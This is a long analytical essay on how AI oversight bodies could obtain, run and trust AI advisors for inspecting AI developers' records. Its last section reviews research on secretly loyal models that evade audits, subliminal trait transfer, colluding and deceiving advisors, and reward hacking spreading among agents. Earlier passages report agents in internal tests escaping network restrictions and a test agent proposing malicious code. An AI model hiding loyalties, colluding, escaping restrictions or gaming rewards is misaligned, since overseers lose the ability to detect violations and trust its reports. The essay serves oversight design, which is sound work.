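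*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) goes further and argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, some weeks before METR published its assessment. She thinks readers may have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Publication also lets outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. This is a good reason to publish what can safely be published, but Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. An overseer's AI with confidential access would be a useful second reader of the redacted material.

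Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right goal yet, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses and gather evidence about them. Vague claims are a problem for AI debate too. Two AIs can argue productively about whether a training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but a debate over whether a company is "managing risk responsibly" would probably produce only generalities.

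### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic had begun giving METR closer access before the assessment came out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, a place to work and internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had committed their companies to such access in September.

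Evaluators who work inside a company can notice things they would not have known to ask about. If an engineer mentions a second data centre over lunch, the evaluators learn that there is another log to request. But they may also come to share the company's outlook, which is a long-standing worry about bank supervisors and other regulators who work closely with the firms they regulate.

Critics have focused more on power and money. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that at most AI companies, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They want a supervisor who can halt a project, and they question whether evaluators are independent if the company pays them or they answer to it. Anthropic itself says evaluators need independence and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR refuses payment, which answers part of the objection, but a company that grants access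 voluntarily can also withdraw it. An evaluator might therefore soften a finding to keep its access, even if nobody asked it to.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in other fields, such as finance, health care and environmental protection. Every system surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information, which outside critics of AI products have struggled to get. The systems differed in who chose and paid the auditor, and the researchers warn that auditors can be compromised when the audited company does either. One remedy is to charge a levy to all supervised firms, as financial regulators commonly do, so that no firm can choose its inspector or stop paying one it dislikes.

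### Power to demand evidence

Some public bodies can require companies to hand over evidence. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers under the EU's AI Act to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026). It can also restrict a model's sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give an overseer's AI a much better starting point than access that the company can refuse.

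But the law may not cover everything an overseer wants to see. The Act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market, so the Commission's powers may be weakest over models used only internally. Work at that stage can already do harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got past network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company.

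American authorities can use more general powers. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded testimony from Anthropic executives in October. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which would let Congress ask for the full METR assessment. Testimony can reveal that a record exists, but executives can prepare for it with the company's own AI, so a committee would still want the documents.

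Staff can also tell an overseer what is missing from the records, but they may not feel safe doing so. Raji and colleagues report that Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. A company could also dismiss someone who had talked to an outside evaluator and cite a breach of confidentiality as the reason.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason. Even if it was, employees elsewhere might hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. A rule stating whom staff may talk to and what they may say would protect employees and give companies a clear basis for acting against real leaks.

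### What access each remedy would need

An AI advisor and an opposing debater both need a complete list of relevant records, with a reason for each one the organization withholds. Without the list, the panel can't apply the rule that treats chips with missing records as having run at full speed. The advisor and debater also need the original records, because an accurate summary can still leave out an important line. The advisor should have these records before the briefing, so it can form a view the organization hasn't influenced.

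A debater needs everything on its subject that its opponent can use, and enough time to read it. It must also be able to quote the records to the panel, in a closed session if necessary. If the overseer's AI may read the log for job 118 but not show the panel the decisive line, the panel must again choose between two unsupported assertions. The panel can be given far less than either AI, since it needs to read only the records they dispute.

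The right to read records doesn't help if the organization has altered them. The organization could send the overseer a cryptographic hash of each record on the day it creates the record. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any later change to the file would produce a different hash. The hash of a large log reveals nothing useful about its contents, so the organization's secrets would be safe. Hashes cannot expose a log that was false from the start, so the overseer should also be able to get evidence from elsewhere, such as the electricity company's record of the site's power use. When existing records can't settle a question, the overseer needs to question staff and run its own tests, including on unreleased models.

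The overseer also needs a way to respond if the organization refuses to hand over evidence. The least disruptive response would be to treat the disputed claim as unproven and keep the model out of use until the organization produces the evidence. A court or another independent body could hear objections that a request is too broad, so that the organization does not decide alone what is relevant.

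The overseer's AI would be a valuable target for spies because it would hold secrets from every organization it inspects. An organization could reasonably insist that the AI read the records on a secure machine and take away only its findings. The organization should not be able to edit those findings, although a neutral official could check them for trade secrets before publication.

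## Where can an oversight body get its AI?

An oversight body with access to the records still needs an AI to read them. In December 2026, the strongest models on sale come from three American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), and the leading companies also have stronger, unreleased models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, are Chinese and some months behind. An overseer that checks one of the leading companies can therefore choose either a strong model from a company with a stake in the outcome or a weaker one that it controls.

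| Source of the AI | Capability | Independence | Cost | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organization's own model | As high as the organization allows | None | Low | Records stay where they are, but the organization may see the overseer's questions |
| A rival company's model | Close to the organization's | Subject to a competitor's interests | Low | Records may reach a competitor |
| An open-weight model | Some months behind | Free of the organization, but shaped by another developer | Computers and technical staff | Records stay with the overseer |
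| A publicly built model | Probably further behind | Depends on the state | Very high | Records stay with the state |
| LawZero's Scientist AI | Not yet known | A non-profit with government funding | Not yet known | Depends on where it runs |

### The organization's model or a rival's

The organization's own model is the easiest for an oversight body to get. The records can stay inside the organization, and if the oversight body and the organization use the same model, neither has the more capable AI. Some evaluators already accept this kind of help, as METR did from Anthropic.

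However, the organization decides which version the overseer gets and can keep a stronger one for its own briefings. If the model runs on the organization's servers, the organization can also read the overseer's questions, and twenty questions about job 118 would reveal which log the panel is worried about. An organization willing to falsify a log might also be willing to keep its model from reporting the problem. A panel could still use the model to search for every record that mentions job 118, because a clerk can check the quotations. But the clerk would not easily notice a record the model had left out.

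A rival company has no reason to build a model that protects the organization. Its model may even be biased against the organization, since a ruling that halts a competitor's project could be worth billions to the rival. But the leading companies also share an interest in lenient rules, because a precedent against one would apply to them all. An overseer can't know which interest will prevail. If there are three leading companies, it could at least check each one with the other two companies' models and investigate wherever those models disagree.

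Secrecy is the bigger problem. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to keep research information from other developers, so it would be very unlikely to let an inspector send the same information to OpenAI's servers. An oversight body can therefore use a rival's model on secret records only if the model runs on a machine whose data the rival cannot read.

### Open-weight and publicly built models

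An overseer can run an open-weight model offline and keep the same version for as long as it likes, so no provider can read its questions or withdraw the service. A lag of a few months behind the best closed models may be tolerable, but the model's country of origin may be harder to accept. An American committee might hesitate to rely on a Chinese model, and such a model would be a poor choice for inspecting a Chinese state project.

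The weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) also don't show an overseer how the developer produced them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) identifies 16 technical challenges in managing the risks of open-weight models, and argues that making these models safe will require open research methods and evaluations as well as open weights.

A government could build its own model, but it would have to compete for staff. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year and that senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even at $500,000 each, a hundred engineers would cost $50 million a year, before the cost of chips. The government could save most of this by further training an open-weight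 model on inspection work, although the new model might keep the original's faults. And if the supervised organization is itself a state project, a model built by the same state is no more independent than the organization's own.

An overseer may need more control over its AI for some tasks than for others. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, and failures could badly harm outsiders. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies run the AI evaluations that need access to a model's internals, and leave more routine audits to private firms under public supervision. They estimate that this could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU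 or the United States. The study did not measure which regimes worked best, but a similar division seems sensible for AI advisors. An overseer could use a commercial model to read published reports and a model under its own control to read secret logs.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build an AI with no goals of its own. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages.

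The first stage, contextualization, separates a claim from the fact that someone made it. The organization's report would enter the data as "the organization stated that its chips averaged 40% of peak speed". The claim that the chips did average 40% is a separate statement, and the system has to estimate its probability. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs can enter as established facts.

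In the second stage, LawZero trains a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate the probabilities that a perfect statistical reasoner would reach from the data. The Predictor's answer *Q*(*y* | *x*) should be close to *P*(*y* | *x*, *D*), the probability of statement *y* given the context *x* and the data *D*.

Suppose the probability that the run broke the cap is 20% before the organization reports anything. If every compliant organization would report compliance, and 90% of those that broke the cap would too, the report lowers the probability only to 18.4% (0.18/0.98). If the electricity company's figures then show a level of power use that is five times as likely with a breach as without one, the probability rises to about 53%. The wording of the report makes no difference unless honest and dishonest organizations would word it differently.

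For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as "job 118 contributed to the finished model". The Predictor evaluates these and averages over them. The system can show the statements with its answer, so a panel would know which records to look for.

Developers usually train chatbots partly on whether people like the answers, which can teach the models to please or manipulate them. LawZero's training would reward the Predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, never for what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance.

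In the last stage, ordinary computer code uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the risk of certain harms compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible Predictors would do this and that nothing in the training favours them. One of the proof's assumptions is that dangerous Predictors are rare, so the result depends on this argument being right.

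The proof also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it assumes that nobody has selected the training data to mislead the system. An organization may select the records it hands over for that purpose, so an overseer would have to keep those records out of the training data or enter them only as the organization's claims.

Contextualization is also unfinished. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but give no complete algorithm, and separating claims from direct measurements can be difficult. For example, a power log is closer to a claim if the organization owns the meter, even though it looks like a direct measurement. They treat most ordinary sources as claims, which is also the right default for an inspector.

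### How far LawZero has come

In July, LawZero had about 40 staff and had not decided what its final product would be (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Its immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to existing models. In September, Canada and Germany promised it up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026), which will help pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada (BetaKit, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

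LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so an overseer can't use its Scientist AI yet. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that Scientist AI will begin by watching other AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and blocking actions that are too likely to cause harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls this kind of monitoring the system's ideal use. The first version may therefore need considerable adaptation before it can assess an organization's reports.

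LawZero's system could also arrive too late, because LawZero will have to keep up with far richer companies. Patriquin reports that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March. LawZero might keep up by adding its method to these companies' models, but an overseer would then depend on them again.

LawZero describes its non-profit structure as protection from commercial and government pressure, yet the Canadian and German governments are now among its main funders. Bengio acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons" and gave this as a reason for LawZero's strong board. A panel inspecting a Canadian or German state project should ask what influence that government has over LawZero.

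### Sharing the most advanced models

If AI organizations had to share their best models, an overseer would not have to use a weaker one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) proposes this requirement because a small group with sole access to very capable AI might use it to seize power. Under the proposal, companies would share advanced capabilities with several independent institutions, including auditors, AI safety institutes and legislators from all major parties.

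Each institution's access would depend on the capability. Forethought would make strategy and persuasion skills public where possible, and otherwise give trusted institutions the same access as the company's executives and the head of state. It would give auditors access to AI research capabilities, so that outsiders have the skill to find any hidden loyalties built into AI systems. If an organization keeps a capability to itself, the institutions should at least be able to monitor its use.

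Equal access has to include computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising the limit on how much computing power an AI agent can use changes how capable it appears. A committee with the organization's best model but only a hundredth of the organization's computing power could still have a weaker advisor than the organization has.

The main objection is security. Every new user adds a risk that a spy or a careless employee will cause a leak. If ten institutions each had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Forethought partly accepts this objection. It would not share military capabilities widely, and it would give cyber capabilities first to people who protect critical systems.

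Institutions can also use a model through a monitored connection without holding a copy. A spy who broke into a committee's office might then steal its conversations, but not the model. The organization could leave in place the model's refusals to help with weapons, because a panel checking a training run doesn't need that help. Cyber skills are harder to separate, since finding a backdoor in training code takes much the same skill as finding a weakness to attack. Limiting access to those skills to a few closely supervised inspectors would be safer. An independent office should keep the connection's logs, because the organization could use them to see what the overseer was investigating.

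Legislatures also need staff who can use the AI they get. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends training, custom tools and technical fellowships for lawmakers. It also recommends reviving the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995, and expanding the ability of the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, to examine AI used in national security. Under its proposals, the government would have to log its use of AI, and software would alert oversight bodies to suspicious behaviour.

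Forethought notes that under a recent executive order, parts of the US government will get new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If Congress is not among the first recipients, its committees will be up to a month behind the agencies they oversee, even if they buy every new model as soon as they can. Giving the relevant committees access on the same day as the agencies would be an easy remedy.

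### If a single project holds the frontier

If governments merged the leading AI efforts into a single international project, the overseer would have no rival company's model of similar strength to use. Forethought warns that outsiders would also know much less than the project about how to create and detect hidden loyalties, and that the AI systems the project used to audit itself might be disloyal too. Without competitors, the project would have less commercial reason to share its best models. But a merger could slow the race between developers and make the models harder to steal.

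Forethought suggests letting several organizations sell access to the models that such a project trains. This would stop one supplier from cutting off an overseer, but every supplier would still be selling the same AI, with the same faults. The overseer could also keep copies of models that separate companies built before the merger. But at the rough pace of 100 rating points every six months, these copies would be 400 points behind after two years.

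The best time to secure AI for the oversight body is before the project begins, while governments still have bargaining power. The project's founding agreement could guarantee overseers the newest model and enough computing power to use it. It could also fund a smaller independent team to build a second model, which would be weaker but trained without the project's involvement.

### An advisor for each state, or one for all

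The members of an international agreement could each bring their own AI advisor or share one. Arms control offers some precedents. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used a database at Uppsala University to analyse 99 ways of verifying compliance in treaties from 1959 to 2015. The paper came out of a short research sprint in April 2026.

| Who inspects | Two-party treaties (61 mechanisms) | Treaties with more parties (38 mechanisms) |
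|---|---|---|
| The parties inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| An institution, new or existing | 5% | 47% |

Two countries can inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. If 100 countries each inspected all the others, there would be 9,900 pairings of inspector and host. A shared institution avoids this, and its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

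Institutions also had a larger role when one party suspected another of cheating. They carried out 9 of the 13 verification mechanisms for such challenges, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Even in treaties with many parties, mutual inspection was slightly more common than inspection by institutions. These figures describe what treaties provided for, so they can't show which kind of inspector caught more violations.

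In an agreement between the United States and China, each side could bring its own advisor, because both have companies that can build one. In a treaty with a hundred members, most members would have to rely on an American or Chinese model, so a shared advisor would make more sense. The treaty's inspectorate could run one American and one Chinese model on the same records and send human inspectors wherever the models' findings differed. Any member that distrusted the result could repeat the analysis with its own AI under the same secrecy rules.

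Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate that would continuously monitor signs of large-scale computing, such as power use and chip exports, and inspect sites when it found an anomaly. They want some inspections to start automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful ally. A shared AI advisor could help detect anomalies without any state having to make an accusation. Chennery and colleagues would start with individual governments overseeing AI companies while countries prepare an international body.

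### Where the AI would run

Running the AI on the overseer's own computers keeps the panel's questions private. But the organization has to send the overseer copies of its secret records, and the overseer needs its own copy of the model. Few leading companies would hand over the weights of their best model, so this arrangement mostly suits open-weight and publicly built models.

If the AI advisor runs inside the organization, the records don't have to leave. But whoever controls the machine might read the advisor's private notes, change its answers or replace it with another model. Confidential computing reduces this risk with special chips that hide a computation from the machine's owner and can prove which program ran. Harack (2026) reports in *AI Verification* that Nvidia's recent AI chips support it.

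Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, AISI and the non-profit OpenMined showed how organizations could inspect a program together and then run it on private data from each, without revealing the data to the others. He thinks the approach is ready for commercial models, but would not count on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

For the most sensitive secrets, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. During a training run, the organization's hardware would produce cryptographic fingerprints of its data in a way the overseer could trust. The organization would later bring the data to the centre, which would check it against the fingerprints, run the overseer's tests and release only the results. This would keep the organization's logs secret, as well as the overseer's tests, so that the organization couldn't prepare for them.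 The same method could keep the AI advisor's instructions secret. Harack expects a full system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

A neutral data centre could prove which model read which records, but not that the model read them fairly. Harack's approach works best with programs that people can inspect line by line, but nobody can inspect a large language model's billions of parameters that way. A freely written summary could also reveal a trade secret, so the two sides could limit each answer to "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", plus the number of one record out of 1,000. Such an answer carries less than 12 bits of information, but the panel would still know which record to open.

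### What oversight bodies use now

AISI is a well-documented example of an oversight body that uses AI in its own work. It has evaluated advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and its staff have access to very capable ones. Its tests of AI agents produce thousands of transcripts, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025), so it uses software to help find the important passages. When one of its test agents proposed malicious code to a public software project, AISI reviewed the full set of runs using automated scanning and expert reading.

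AISI has also worked on checking evaluation tools and its own systems. In July 2025, it published a statistical method for measuring how reliable AI graders are. NIST, the US standards agency, later contributed to a joint paper with AISI and other evaluators on building and testing transcript scanners. In July 2026, AISI's engineers used advanced models to look for security mistakes in their own research platform.

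These tools are useful precedents for an AI advisor, but AISI usually runs the tests itself, so unlike a panel, it doesn't have to ask the tested party for the transcripts. Legislatures are worse placed because, as Forethought points out, they often lack both access and technical capacity.

A committee could still set up a modest advisor now. It could use models from two companies it isn't inspecting to read the published reports, and an open-weight model on an isolated computer to read confidential records. Two or three technical staff could probably run this if they tested the models first.

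## How can an oversight body tell whether its AI can be trusted?

Suppose the panel's advisor reads all 1,000 records of the training run and reports no breach, although job 118 was training and put the run over the cap. The advisor may have made a mistake, but three other explanations are more worrying. It might be secretly loyal to the organization and have deliberately not reported the job. It might share a blind spot with the organization's AI, so that both honestly classify the job as a test. Or it might be cooperating with the organization's AI, for example because each does better if neither reports the other.

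The panel would see the same clean report in every case. A test with known answers could expose the blind spot, but a disloyal or cooperating advisor might answer the test correctly and hide only real violations.

### Secret loyalties

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) defines a model as secretly loyal if someone has intentionally made it advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without disclosing that it does so. A narrow loyalty might make an advisor skip any job with a certain code in its name. An advisor with a broad loyalty wouldn't need a code, because it would work out for itself what helps the organization in each inspection.

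In its earlier report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought considers executives at leading AI companies the most likely to plant a loyalty in a model, though officials, senior employees and foreign states could also do it. If AI does most of a company's research, one loyal generation of models could build the same loyalty into the next. An overseer that borrows the organization's newest model could therefore get one with a loyalty that someone planted several generations earlier.

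Primitive versions of secretly loyal AIs already exist. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can already train open-weight models to have loyalties that auditors miss when they can only converse with the model. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. An oversight panel would not want an advisor that did this, whether or not anyone intended it.

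### What audits have found and missed

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to conceal that it did so. Three of four teams discovered the hidden objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

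In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI auditor to repeat the exercise many times. They planted 14 behaviours across 56 versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained every version not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor, a small 2025 model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

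| What the auditor could use | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5 |
| Conversation, plus a helper that wrote many passages for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Conversation, plus a helper that wrote many openings for the model's answers | 51.6 |
| Conversation, plus transcripts from another automated audit | 30.9 |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3 |

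These rates make the auditor look more reliable than it is. Even after a successful run, a panel might have to investigate as many as nine false accusations before it reached the true one. On the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and been trained most strongly not to confess, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

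Tools that read the model's internal activity sometimes helped the auditor a lot. With one of them, the auditor detected a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. But on the models trained most strongly against confessing, the auditor did slightly worse with such tools than with conversation alone, partly because it often ignored useful tools or followed false leads. A more capable auditor might do better, although a more capable model might also hide more.

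In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied a case closer to the overseer's problem. They gave three small open-weight models a loyalty to a particular politician. The models encouraged users to act on extreme views when doing so would help that politician. The loyalty showed about 70% of the time in such conversations, but at most 2.5% of the time when the user's views did not fit and at most 1% when a different politician stood to gain.

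The auditors could question the models and prompt them in unusual ways, but could not see inside them. They found nothing until they knew which politician the models served, even when they knew which kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. Once they knew the politician's name, their methods succeeded 0–17% of the time. Even telling them everything about the loyalty didn't settle whether a model had it. With that information, an automated auditor drew loyal-looking behaviour from the three models in 40–50% of conversations, but also from one model with no planted loyalty in 70% of conversations.

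Checking the training data worked better. Another AI rated 100 random conversations from a data set in which one in eight carried the loyalty, and five of the seven it found most concerning did carry it. When only one in 32 conversations carried the loyalty, one of the three it found most concerning did. These numbers are very small, but one correct find would be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger did not test tools that read a model's internal activity.

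Without the training data, an auditor could test the AI for loyalty to every plausible principal in every plausible situation. With 50 principals, 40 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think such a search would usually require too many resources, while *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that the list of possible principals is short enough to search. An overseer's list is shorter than most because the overseer mainly needs to rule out loyalty to the organization, its leaders, its government and the advisor's supplier. With five principals and four kinds of inspection, the search would take only 400 conversations.

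A panel could also give the advisor old files with known violations, once under the organization's name and once under a rival's. If the advisor misses 20% of the violations under the rival's name and 40% under the organization's, the panel should stop using it, whatever the cause. Staff would have to disguise more than the name, since an advisor might recognize an organization by its chips or the style of its reports.

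### Traits that pass through training data

Training data has been the most useful evidence in these audits, but a model can acquire a trait from data that shows no sign of it. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers made a "teacher" model favour owls and had it continue number sequences. A "student" model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal. Students also gave more dangerous answers after training on numbers from a malicious teacher, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

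The effect appeared only when the two models were very similar, such as two versions of the same original model. Alex Cloud, one of the researchers, explained that training a student to resemble its teacher in one respect also makes it more like the teacher in others. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the researchers had not removed every meaningful reference to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not identify which ones carried the trait.

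*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later found that preferences can pass even between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. In its experiments with number sequences, though, the effect was much smaller between unrelated models. Between copies of one small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any student in the comparison group, and the typical increase among that 97% was 35 percentage points. Between two model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences can also pass between families through ordinary text that filters do not flag.

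These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, and no model in them passed on anything as complicated as a disposition to protect one organization during inspections. Still, an oversight body that adapts an open-weight model for inspection work should record which models wrote its training examples and should not use examples written by the inspected organization's AI, even after reading them carefully.

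### Blind spots that two advisors share

An honest advisor can still miss what the organization's AI missed, and a second advisor may miss it too. If each of two advisors misses a share *p* of violations, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two advisors each miss 20% of violations. If their errors are independent, the correlation between them, *r*, is 0, and both advisors miss 4% of violations. If *r* is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. Adding the second advisor then reduces missed violations from 20 in 100 to 12, not to the 4 the panel might have expected.

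Adding advisors may hardly help. Suppose the correlation arises because all the advisors reason identically on half of the violations and err independently on the other half. Ten advisors would still all miss the same 10% or so of violations, and their unanimity would make the panel more confident in the wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this similarity called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so CAPA compares their agreement with what chance alone would produce:

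(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the example with 100 violations, each advisor is right about 80. Independent advisors would both be right about 64 and both wrong about 4, so they would agree on 68. Advisors with a correlation of 0.5 would agree on 84. Their CAPA score is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. For questions with more than two possible answers, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

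Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They grouped models of similar accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions.

They also found that AI judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. An advisor that resembles the organization's AI may therefore find that AI's explanation of job 118 more convincing than it should.

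This evidence is limited because the models are now old, multiple-choice questions differ from inspections, and Goel and colleagues found a correlation but did not show that similarity causes the favouritism. Instead of relying on the general trend, an overseer can give candidate advisors the same past cases, count the violations that each pair misses together, and choose a pair that shares few misses. A slightly less accurate second advisor may be the better choice if its errors overlap less with the first advisor's. If the first advisor misses 20% of violations and the second misses 25%, but their errors are independent, only 5% of violations will get past both.

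### Advisors that cooperate with the AI they check

Having several AI systems adds no safety if they collude against their overseers, as some people expect very capable systems to do. Drexler (2022), in *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, argues that collusion depends on conditions that people can control. It is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. Overseers can make it harder by using many systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, restricting communication between them, and rewarding them for exposing one another, since a deception that needs every system's cooperation fails if one reports it.

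Suppose each of three advisors has a 30% chance of going along with a deception by the organization's AI. If those chances are independent, all three go along only 2.7% of the time. If the advisors are copies of one model, the chance that all three go along could be close to 30%. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest when the systems really differ, and the findings of Goel and colleagues suggest that this is becoming harder to achieve.

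Using models from several suppliers should help most against secret loyalties. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that secret loyalties are uncorrelated across companies, so one company's model can check another's. An executive who plants a loyalty in one company's model usually has no access to a rival's. However, the essay also predicts that several states will have covert access to the leading AI companies by the time AI automates those companies' research. A state with people inside two companies could plant the same loyalty in both models.

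In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) consider how to give an AI advisor a reason to tell the truth. They argue that people trust human regulators mainly because of the regulators' incentives. A regulator who takes a bribe risks losing a great deal, and officials may later discover a bad decision. The paper suggests keeping an advisor's weights and memory so that people can review its decisions once they know more and reward it accordingly. It also suggests training advisors to have goals unrelated to those of the systems they check.

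Their reasoning treats the advisor as if it weighs up the likely results of its actions. Let *D* be the value to the advisor of behaving properly, *S* the value of a successful deception, *C* the value of the outcome if someone catches it, and *q* the chance of that. The advisor has no reason to deceive if

*D* > (1 − *q*) × *S* + *q* × *C*

In one example, developers train an AI to care only about a score between 0 and 1. It receives 0.9 by default and 0 if someone catches it misbehaving. If the chance of being caught is above 10%, misbehaving lowers its expected score, even if it would receive a 1 whenever it isn't caught. An oversight body could raise its AI advisor's chance of being caught above 10% by planting test violations among the real ones. If a fifth of the violations the advisor sees are tests, and it can't tell which, it has at least a 20% chance of being caught each time it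 hides one.

The calculation fails if the advisor cares about something besides its score. If helping the organization's AI were worth 10 on the same scale, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 91%. Clymer and colleagues rate the argument as easy to apply but weak, because nobody can be confident that they have described an AI's motives correctly. A panel would also find the reviews difficult, because it seldom learns the right answer later and cannot keep the weights of a commercial model.

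They also propose "watchdog" AIs that are rewarded for proving that another system has misbehaved and penalized for unfounded accusations. This requires people who can verify the accusations, and watchdogs that don't collude with the other systems to collect rewards. Human overseers could also be intimidated. In a survey of 30 people by Clymer and colleagues, 17% said they would not report a misbehaving AI that threatened to make them suffer later.

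AI systems can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without any agreement between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

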